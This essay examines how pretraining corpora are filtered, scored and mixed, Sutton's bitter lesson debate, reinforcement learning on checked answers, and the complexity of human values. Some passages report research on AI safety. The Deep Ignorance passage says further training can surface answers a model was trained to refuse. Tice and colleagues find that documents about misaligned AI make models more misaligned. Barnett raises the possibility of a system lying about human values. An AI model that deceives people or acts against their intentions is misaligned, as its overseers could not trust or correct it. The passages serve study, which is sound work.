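*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports a similar reduction for Arquivo.pt, an archive of the Portuguese web. A check on web addresses left 3.44 billion entries. Text extraction, filtering rules and deduplication then reduced these to 148 million, or 4.3%, before any scoring for quality.

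### Whose text the rules remove

These rules measure things like a document's length and its proportion of letters, not whether it is true or well argued. The usual limits suit ordinary English prose.

How much each rule appears to remove depends on when it runs. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline whose language filter removed 81% of the tokens in part of one crawl, while a set of quality rules that ran later removed 1.4%. Olmo 3's English filter removed only 2.4% of documents, but it ran after most of the other rules, and many pages in other languages had presumably already failed a rule on length or symbols. Ettinger and colleagues put the English filter late because it is slow, and they note that the order doesn't affect what survives.

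Experience with other languages supports that guess. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the chip company NVIDIA applied filters like those it used for English to pages in fifteen languages. The company had to turn some filters off for certain languages because they wrongly rejected so many pages. A filter meant to remove junk can therefore remove unfamiliar writing too.

Standard filtering rules can also remove useful technical writing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents the training of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. Reflection tested a standard set of rules from a corpus called MassiveWeb on web pages about mathematics, code and science that it had already selected as good. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group, or 1.8 trillion in total. Reflection therefore sorted its 97 billion distinct pages by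 subject and filtered each subject differently. This evidence depends on Reflection's own selection being sound, but the rules would have removed so much text that some of it must have been useful.

### What a quality score measures

After applying such rules, most developers rank the remaining pages with a quality classifier. Olmo 3's classifier uses fastText, which judges a page mainly by its words. It was trained to distinguish examples of good text from 30 gigabytes of ordinary filtered web text. The good examples included explanations from the forum ELI5 (where people ask for simple answers), real conversations with ChatGPT, and two other collections of chatbot training text, at least one of them written by models.

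A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer more than it resembles a typical web page. This is a reasonable standard for training a future chatbot, but a sonnet or a parish newsletter might score badly without being bad writing. The examples, some of them written by models, served as an implicit definition of quality, so nobody had to state one.

This approach follows DCLM, a corpus project from 2024. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), DCLM's main dataset consists of the top 10% of deduplicated, filtered web pages ranked by a fastText classifier. The previous generation of Olmo models trained largely on web pages from that dataset.

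Reflection instead wrote a prompt for each subject and had models grade several thousand random pages from 0 to 4. It used the grades to compare possible filters by a measure of efficiency:

e = (average grade of the text kept − average grade of all the text) / (share of tokens removed)

Suppose a filter removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average grade from 2.0 to 2.3. Its efficiency is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Removing pages at random would have an efficiency of zero on average. The formula measures only agreement with the grading model, so a filter that copies that model's mistakes also scores well.

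Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) mentions that NVIDIA's classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative pages machine-translated into English, including advertisements and everyday conversations. NVIDIA discovered this after training had begun.

### Choosing data by benchmark score

Developers also compare datasets by training on them. In a data ablation, they train otherwise identical models on different data and keep whichever data gives the better test results. The institute used a version of this to set the proportions of topics and sources in Olmo 3:

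1. It trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different random proportions. The rule of thumb was five models per category, so 24 topics would need about 120.
2. It measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted an equation for each task that predicts this result from the proportions.
3. It searched for the proportions with the best predicted average, without repeating any category more than about four to seven times.

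The chosen mix had a far larger share of science and software pages than the web does, and more Python code and less Java. To check that the method could be used to improve a particular skill, the institute trained models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The scores below are losses in bits per byte of the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Mix | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
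|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned for general questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Tuned for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Tuned for all tasks | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mix performed best on its own target, with no change to the model's design or the amount of training. Every tuned mix also beat the natural proportions in all three columns, so much of the gain did not depend on which target the mix was tuned for.

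Designers of early AI systems wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. Anna Rogers, who wrote the ICLR Blogposts essay on human knowledge in language models, sees data ablations as a return to this practice. In her view, developers who select training text to suit chosen benchmarks are sampling hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing it down.

I think the charge, taken literally, is too strong for the topic proportions, because a few dozen percentages can't specify hundreds of separate patterns.

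In the main training run, the people who choose the text can only favour broad kinds of it. They can target particular skills more directly in midtraining, a shorter phase that follows, in which Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens chosen for that purpose. For each problem in MATH, a well-known collection of competition problems, the Allen Institute for AI had a model generate 100 new ones and write solutions as Python programs. In trial runs, these solutions raised the MATH score by 20.7 points per billion tokens, against 0.7 for ordinary web pages on mathematics. They also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.9 points per billion tokens. The comparison with web pages favours the solutions, because they came to only 0.24 billion tokens and gains per token usually shrink as a dataset grows, but the gap is still very wide.

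The institute kept four benchmarks out of these decisions to check for overfitting. Each tested a broad skill the institute was already trying to improve. The institute could therefore use them to detect a data mix that suited particular questions too closely, but not to determine whether it had chosen the right skills.

Benchmarks are more like a specification than the corpus is, because developers adopt them as standards and count a wrong answer as the model's error. When developers use benchmark scores to choose training text, the people who wrote the questions indirectly supply part of the standard that the corpus lacks.

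To judge proposed changes, Reflection relied more on loss than on test questions. It estimated how much computation its existing recipe would need to reach the same loss as the changed recipe, and divided that by the computation the changed recipe had used. A result of 1.2 means the existing recipe would have needed 20% more. Reflection ignored differences below 5% as noise and rejected changes that hurt other tests. It also shrank the pool of text for its smaller trial models so they repeated each source about as often as the final model would. Otherwise, a very strict filter could look good in a short trial and then leave too little text for the full run.

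### A selection of 59 megabytes

Suppose that curators keep 10% of one billion documents, the same fraction as in DCLM. They could send their selection to someone who already has all the documents by marking each one with a 1 or a 0. Because only one document in ten gets a 1, an efficient code needs less than one bit for each:

H(0.1) = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

For a billion documents this comes to 469 million bits, or about 59 megabytes. Almost any random selection would need a list that long.

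Curators don't write such a list. They might write a 2,000-character prompt, have a model use it to grade a sample of pages, and train a small classifier on the grades to score the rest. The prompt is 2 kilobytes, about 1/30,000 the size of the list.

The rule includes more than the prompt. An instruction to grade pages for educational value works only because the grading model has already learned, from its own corpus, what people tend to call educational. The classifier's file could be larger than 59 megabytes, but a file can be much larger than the information it contains, as an untrained network's file is. The same classifier can also sort a hundred billion documents, for which the list would be a hundred times longer.

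Olmo 3 gives a real case. Listing which 3.15 billion of the 9.7 billion deduplicated web pages went into training would take about 0.91 bits per page, or 1.1 gigabytes. The institute set the sampling with a curve for each topic:

f(x) = 0 for x < a, and C · (x − a)^p · e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a

Here x is a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and f(x) is how many times to use text of that rank. The institute set a to 0.40, which discards the bottom 40%, and allowed the best text to appear at most seven times. It then fitted C, p and λ so that each topic supplied the required number of tokens. Three fitted numbers for each of 24 topics make 72, which fit in 288 bytes at four bytes each. Those bytes set only how many times to use text of each rank, and they depend on the classifiers to rank the pages.

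Curators thus determine much of the corpus with short rules. In the example, raising the cut-off from 10% to 20% changes one digit and admits another 100 million documents. The curators have judged hardly any of these documents individually and do not know what most of them contain. They choose the rule and learn its effects from the trained model.

### Experiments that change only the data

Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Adaptive Data Optimization, a way of choosing data without benchmarks. It tracks the loss on each source during training and draws more text from the sources where the loss is falling faster. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The model trained with this method did better on seven tasks than one trained on a uniform sample, and it predicted text from two other corpora better.

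The researchers who proposed epiplexity later estimated from the loss curves that the adaptive selection also contained more learnable structure. Their estimate adds up reductions in loss, and the selection method favours sources where loss is falling, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The better results on separate tasks and corpora don't have that problem.

Developers can also remove a subject from the corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A plausible reason is that a model trained to refuse a question may still have the answer in its weights, and further training can bring it out. If the answer was never in the corpus, anyone tampering with the model has to supply it. Filtering should work best for facts that a capable model couldn't work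 out from the remaining text.

Adding text to the corpus can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Models trained on more synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, were noticeably more misaligned themselves. More documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

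A corpus doesn't rank good advice above bad, but the mix of documents in it still affects what a model does. Unlike ordinary web pages, the documents Tice and colleagues added were included to influence the model. The researchers judged the outcome with separate tests of behaviour, so the standard for good behaviour still came from outside the text. Their models were much smaller than current commercial systems, where the size of the effect may differ.

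### Text that models wrote

Nearly 58% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote or rewrote it. This synthetic text makes up only about 1% of all the text Olmo 3 was trained on before post-training, because the institute deliberately kept question-and-answer text and similar material out of the main run. The web pages in the training data may also include unlabelled model-written text.

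NVIDIA has used synthetic text on a much larger scale. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it had one of Alibaba's Qwen models rephrase web pages of medium-high quality, using five prompts. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, more than a third the size of Olmo 3's whole pretraining mix. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only the highest-scoring pages.

Rogers argues in her ICLR Blogposts slides that synthetic text can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. For example, a model can rewrite an article about a bridge as a dialogue or a quiz, which gives the next model examples of those formats to learn from. But the first model can't supply the bridge's height unless that figure was in the article or in the model's own training text.

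Rewriting prompts used in practice make the division less clear. *Deep Ignorance* includes a prompt in its appendix for turning a dense scientific document into a lecture. The model must keep all the findings and numbers and add explanations, examples and connections to the real world. It can't take these additions from the document, so it either draws on what it learned from other writers or makes them up. If it makes them up, the corpus then contains claims that no person made.

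Rogers's claim is also too strong for subjects where a program can check the answer. A newly generated mathematics problem with a correct solution is new content, even if its style is borrowed. No such check exists for facts about people and places, so the claim holds for them.

People therefore still supply most of the facts in a corpus, but a smaller share of its sentences. This matters because the loss depends on the exact tokens. A model trained on a rephrased page has to predict the wording of the Qwen model that rewrote it, rather than the original author's.

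## Whether language models are evidence for the bitter lesson

Language models are a disputed case for the bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's claim that scalable general methods beat built-in human knowledge, because most of what they learn comes from text that people wrote, but no designer built it into the learning program. Some researchers have used the claim to justify training ever larger language models, while Sutton expects other systems to overtake them.

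### The argument of 2019

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the falling price of computation. A researcher who treats the available computation as fixed can improve a system mainly by adding what people know about the problem. Within a few years, however, much more computation becomes affordable, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on human knowledge.

He gives four cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on very deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks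 that learned their own features replaced methods that searched for edges and other shapes chosen by researchers.

In each case, Sutton argues, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. He thinks building in knowledge tends to conflict with using more computation, though it need not, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods for finding that complexity. He wants agents that can discover things as people do, without containing what people have already discovered.

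Sutton hardly mentions training data. He refers to "huge training sets" once, in a sentence about speech recognition, where he lists them beside computation and says deep learning relies even less on human knowledge. But people had transcribed the recordings used to train speech recognisers and labelled the pictures used to train vision networks. If human-made data counts as human knowledge, two of Sutton's four cases are mixed evidence for the bitter lesson, just as language models are.

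### Two claims under one name

People use the bitter lesson to support two claims. The design claim is that designers do not need to build their knowledge of a subject into the learner. The data claim is that a system can become capable without any human knowledge, even in its training data.

Language models are strong evidence for the design claim. Frederick Jelinek, who worked on speech recognition, is supposed to have joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, a line Rogers quotes in her slides for ICLR Blogposts. Developers of language models have gone further and use no rules of grammar. But both kinds of system learned from human speech or writing, so they don't support the data claim. AlphaZero does support the data claim, for board games with known rules.

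In her essay for ICLR Blogposts, Rogers points out that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves what she calls a loophole for the handmade resources it trains on. She also distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. She doubts that many language researchers seriously accept the hard reading, because large models still make factual errors and can mistake text they were given to process for instructions.

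Sutton's reasons for expecting built-in knowledge to fail apply only partly to a corpus. Adding text does not complicate the learner, because a script like Karpathy's stays the same length whatever file it reads. Gathering another trillion tokens also takes far less of researchers' time than writing rules, although curation and data ablations now take up more of it. Sutton's concern about plateaus does apply, because a method that depends on human text may stop improving when developers run out of useful text.

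### Sutton's view of language models in 2025 and 2026

In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models are evidence for the bitter lesson. Sutton agrees that they use massive computation, but says they are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more human knowledge improves them, he says, and feels good, as it did to the chess researchers. He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. Language models would then be another instance of the bitter lesson, as a method built on human knowledge that a more scalable one overtook.

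Sutton also objects that language models don't learn from experience, by which he means a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. An agent learning from experience predicts what will follow from an action, observes what does follow, and corrects itself. A language model learns what a person said in some situation, and its training method provides no feedback during use on whether its answer was right. Patel replies that next-token prediction already consists of making a prediction and adjusting to the surprise. Sutton considers the next token to be the model's action, not a prediction of how the world will respond to that action.

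The two descriptions apply to different periods. Pretraining compares every prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so an unexpected reply from a user changes only the model's input. Sutton also denies that predicting tokens is a goal, because the predictions don't influence the tokens. His position is close to the conclusion that a corpus specifies a predictor but not good conduct, though he argues from what he thinks intelligence requires.

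Sutton softened his position slightly in 2026, or at least stated it more evenly. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports him saying at MIT that we will have to see whether an opposing approach supersedes language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he calls them "both a positive example and a negative example" because they made enormous scaling possible, but the internet is finite and the world is far larger than what people have stored there. When an interviewer suggested that the lesson was about scaling with computation rather than with data, Sutton changed "data" to "human input". The correction matters because an agent learning from experience also needs a great deal of data. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" but have been enemies in practice.

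He thinks model-written text does not solve the problem. Javed, his former student and business partner, explained that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, and that nobody would produce it if the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. For example, he said, experts would have to work out what the right training data looked like before a drone could learn to navigate by echolocation. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that a loss curve could show which dataset works better. Developers can automate much of the choice this way, but someone still has to pick the text or tests on which to measure the loss.

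### Free games and written text

Rogers traces the confusion to Sutton's opening examples. A chess or Go program can generate as many games as its computation allows, choose which positions to learn from, and rely equally on every result. By contrast, developers of language models can train only on texts that people have already written, and the quality of those texts depends on what the writers were trying to achieve. Rogers concludes that scaling made language models more dependent on human knowledge and gave researchers less control over that knowledge.

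The usual rules for training, about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens and about 20 tokens per parameter, show how this happens. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C ≈ 0.3 · D²

where C is the number of operations. The text required therefore grows as the square root of the computation.

| Operations | Parameters | Tokens of text | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 300 billion |
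| 3 × 10²⁵ | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 3 trillion |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 30 trillion |

A hundred times as much computation calls for ten times as much text, which is Rogers's point. The bottom row would need about 17 times as much text as the whole pretraining mix of Olmo 3. But the computation spent on each token also rises tenfold from row to row, so there is also a case for crediting computation. Developers can depart from the rule, for instance by repeating text, though each repetition helps less than the last.

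Rogers's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI had exclusive access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, when it reported its results. Rogers takes this as a sign that even a leading company thinks relying on human knowledge of the task is the best strategy. But she doesn't establish how OpenAI used the problems, and she mentions that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without privileged access.

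Some commentators regard language models as a clear example of the bitter lesson. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* credits scale with everything from GPT-2's coherent sentences to GPT-6's work on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. But scale here includes both training data and computation, which grew together, so we can't tell from the models' progress how much each contributed.

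Sutton's own account of the field offers a better defence, because he counts language models as a success for the design claim. He told Patel that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles, and called systems filled with human knowledge strong. He thinks the weak methods have "totally won", and he was pleasantly surprised that neural networks did so well at language, where symbolic methods had long dominated.

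### Human text as a starting stock

Patel's main reply to Sutton, in a later post for Dwarkesh Podcast, is that imitation and reinforcement learning can be stages of the same process. He argues that a model of what humans say can serve as a prior, a set of initial beliefs from which to learn how the world works. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. As StationLM's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) summarises it, civilisation needed fossil fuels before it could move to renewable energy, and AI may likewise need human text as an intermediate step.

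Sutton had rejected the idea of a prior when Patel raised it in the interview. He said prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, so there must be some way to check it, and the language-model framework does not define which response is right. This objection no longer applies once developers add a goal and a way of checking success. Patel gave the example of models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding the proof. But he considers mathematics a special case because its operations are known in advance, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds.

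The comparison with fossil fuels shows that a limited resource can be useful, but not that human text is necessary. Sutton grants that researchers could always start with human knowledge and scale up later, but he says that in practice they became locked into it and lost to more scalable methods. Go supports his claim, since AlphaGo Zero overtook the network trained on human games in less than a day. Nobody has been able to make the same comparison between training with and without human data for a system that writes, programs and answers questions.

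Starting from nothing could take far more computation outside games. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, agrees with Sutton that babies and animals do not learn by imitation, but argues that discarding the results of evolution and culture would mean computing them all again. Karpathy takes a similar view in an essay that MarketNews reposted, calling pretraining "our crappy evolution". Animals are born with brains prepared by evolution, and nobody is going to rerun evolution, so developers use internet documents to avoid starting from scratch.

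According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy nevertheless agrees with Sutton that the leading language models lack a single clean algorithm that could be left to learn from the world on its own, since people shape the pretraining data, the fine-tuning examples and the rewards. But he doesn't accept AlphaZero as proof that a better way exists, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

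Patel also appealed to human culture, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone. People copy their elders and make small changes, and the skill accumulates over generations. Sutton accepted this account but called such copying a small addition to trial-and-error learning. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

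They were partly talking about different abilities. A squirrel's skills do not depend on anyone's writing, but even modern mathematicians and doctors depend on writing for theirs. By 2026 the disagreement about whether to use human text at all had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that learning about human culture should be part of an agent's experience, and that developers can do as much pretraining as they like. He objects that the model stops learning after pretraining.

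### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Developers already combine the two approaches by pretraining a model on text and then letting it practise on problems whose answers a program can check.

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For mathematics it may compare the final number with a stored answer, and for programming it may run tests.
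3. The training program raises the probability of the attempts that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest.

In symbols, the change to the weights is proportional to

Σ (rⱼ − r̄) · ∇ log p(yⱼ)

where rⱼ is the reward for attempt yⱼ, r̄ is the average reward, and the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more probable. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25.

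If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. This is why starting from random weights is so difficult. An untrained model that chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens has one chance in 125 trillion of producing a particular three-token answer, and most solutions are far longer. Patel told Sutton that human text lets models get some answers right, so that they can then train on experience. These odds support Patel's point for this kind of training. AlphaZero avoided the problem because even two players moving at random finish their games, and one of them often wins.

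Training on checked answers also adds few bits from outside. Someone who had the old weights, the training code, the random seed and the problems could rebuild the new weights from a list of which attempts passed. For ten million attempts, that list takes at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, while a large model takes gigabytes from its corpus. As with AlphaZero, the training can still achieve a lot.

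Patel raised a related worry he had heard from the philosopher Toby Ord. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, was a general method, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. Ord wondered whether reinforcement learning provides too little information to teach an agent more than one thing at a time. Sutton answered that DeepMind had not set out to build one agent for all the games. He added that his agents would learn from everything they sense, including reward, which is a small but crucial part. Training that uses only a pass or a fail leaves out most of what he means by experience.

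The method moves part of the specification into the problems and the checkers. A failed test counts as the model's error, so a checker has the direction of fit for skills that a pretraining corpus lacks. But people have to supply the checker, or at least build the system that does. Rogers cites Sutskever for the view that reinforcement learning after pretraining requires more knowledge engineering than pretraining itself.

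In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever compared pretraining with reinforcement learning. He said that developers did not have to choose data for pretraining because they used all of it. With reinforcement learning, they have to decide which skills to train, and he had heard that all the companies have teams building new practice environments. He suspected that researchers get ideas for these environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on. His description of pretraining fits its early years better than the present, when developers discard most of the web pages they collect. Still, deciding how to mark a solution takes more knowledge of a subject than deciding to include web pages about it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he also described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow.

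### Whether practice adds abilities

If practice with a checker only makes a model use what it learned from text more reliably, the abilities still come from the corpus. If practice creates new abilities, computation supplies some of them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt,

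pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves each of seven 90% of the time and never solves the other three. These invented figures give the following averages.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
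| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The trained models' successful solutions were mostly ones the base model was already reasonably likely to produce. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did widen the range of problems a model could solve. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mainly draw out abilities the base model already has.

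One reply is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially if the answer is a small whole number. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on competition mathematics however many attempts they allowed. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how reliable that judge was.

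Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest.

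These results conflict less than they seem to. A language model gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, so any base model would eventually solve everything if it had unlimited attempts. Saying that an ability was already present is therefore meaningful only given a limit on computation. A skill that would appear once in a trillion attempts is absent in practice, and training that makes it common has added something. The experiments by Yue and colleagues suggest that short, narrow training mostly improves reliability, while the NVIDIA result suggests that longer and more varied training can do more. All these models were fairly small and date from 2025, so the findings don't set a limit for systems that have since had far more such training.

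### Practice without outside problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems as well. One model invents small programming tasks and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, one of which is missing. The model must predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

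The reward for proposing a task is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, except that the reward is zero if the model never solves it. A task it always solves also has a reward of zero, so the reward is highest for tasks that are hard but possible. Trained this way without any outside problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved at both programming and mathematics, and on average it outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people.

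This is good evidence that a model doesn't need a human-written problem for everything it practises. It doesn't support the data claim, because the researchers began with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had already trained on trillions of tokens. They also chose the programming language, the kinds of task and the reward. The version that began with extra pretraining on program code gained more from the practice, which suggests that a model's pretraining data affects how much it can teach itself.

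### Experience without human text, as of late 2026

As of October 2026, nobody is publicly known to have trained a broadly capable system without human text. The closest are game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which do not write, program or answer questions.

Sutton's own proposal, OaK (short for options and knowledge), is still a design. An option is a way of behaving that the agent can start and later stop, such as walking to a door. According to the abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture*, the agent constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model. Every part keeps learning, and each weight has its own adjustable learning rate. At MIT, Sutton compared this process to a baby working out how to make a toy repeat a sound.

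He also said there that the core of such a system might take only about five pages of code, which is roughly the length of Karpathy's script for training a small language model. Despite their similar length, the two programs would get the complexity that their designers left out from different sources, since Karpathy's script reads it from a file that people wrote and an OaK agent would have to find it by acting.

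The missing part is a reliable way to keep learning. When a neural network trains on new material, it often loses what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), and after long training it can also lose the capacity to learn. The Tech reports that Sutton told his MIT audience this is the main reason he can't show large examples of OaK. He told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". One of his group's remedies, continual backprop, keeps adding a few units with new random weights during training.

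Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the company ultimately wants a trillion-parameter agent that can keep learning and planning as it acts, using only 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since the memory alone would probably use more power than that. Fortune (2026) names Adaption Labs, Core Automation and Ineffable Intelligence as other companies working on continual learning. Ineffable Intelligence's founder, David Silver, led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero work at DeepMind. He also wrote a 2025 essay with Sutton in which, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they announced an "Era of Experience".

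AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but a system that learns in the real world can harm people with its mistakes. Rogers imagines a company that trains its customer service chatbot on live customers. She also thinks a system must depend on people when human knowledge is a large part of what it has to model. An agent could learn about friction by pushing things, but it would have to read a court's judgment, or ask someone who had, to learn what the court decided last year.

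The lack of a rival system is only weak evidence that none could work. Javed argues that a new kind of algorithm would almost certainly perform worse at first, and that the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept this.

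## What the corpus leaves open about a system's aims

Someone has to decide what a system should aim at, whether it learns from human text or from its own experience. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, need an objective that people can state. Because the objective has to direct a powerful search, the outcomes that score highest on it must also be good. These requirements long seemed to conflict, because some of the outcomes that scored highest on short goals were terrible, and nobody could write down a long goal that was correct. But a corpus contains much of what people have written about good and bad outcomes, so perhaps a short objective can refer to that material instead of repeating it.

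### Wishes and the complexity of value

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user's mother is inside a burning building. The machine doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her from a photograph and sets it to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her alive, uninjured and calm, but specified only distance in the wish. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

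Yudkowsky later stated the general claim in *Complexity of value* that if a system is to do right "without further looking at humans" once its designers finish building it, its preferences must contain a large amount of information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. He derives this from three narrower claims: people want many independent things, no simple principle generates them all, and a description missing a small part may lose most of the value.

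Yudkowsky cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, to show that people want many independent things. A system that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if that was its best way to make them happier. With enough power, it could produce more happiness by keeping a large number of brains at maximum happiness, and it would no longer provide freedom.

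His argument against a simple principle is weaker because it relies on a count that applies to strings chosen at random. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes has a description as short as 990 bytes, but human values come from evolution and culture, which may have left patterns in them. Yudkowsky considers a short program that finds human values by rerunning evolution many times. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computation and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. His claim is therefore closer to one about epiplexity than one about pure Kolmogorov complexity, since it concerns what designers could feasibly run.

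He suggests that 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might secure none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes were the ones requiring somebody to be conscious and enjoy the good life described. That example shows that some omissions would be disastrous, but not that most would.

Language models don't refute the complexity of value, because pretraining supplies the large amount of human data that the condition excludes. If anything, they fit the claim, since they take gigabytes from their corpora. Yudkowsky also denies only that a "simple and non-meta" solution exists. In the discussion under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, another copy of the same text, a reader asked what "non-meta" meant. The reply listed meta solutions, such as a system that notices when its examples of human values are ambiguous and asks people about them. Anything that adds a level of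 indirection instead of hard-coding the goal would count. A short instruction to consult a learned description of human values is a meta solution, so the complexity of value doesn't rule it out.

### Barnett's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had brought such an instruction within reach. He accepted that MIRI's researchers never expected a highly intelligent system to misunderstand people. But he recalled that they also described a separate problem, value identification, which is to produce a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Understanding alone doesn't provide one, because a system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent.

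Barnett thought GPT-4, then a new model from OpenAI, was on the way to providing such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions in words anyone could read, and it generally did what users meant. He expected its successors to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. One reader summarised his position as the claim that human values could now be specified in a very short message, a piece of code that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett called this reasonably accurate. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

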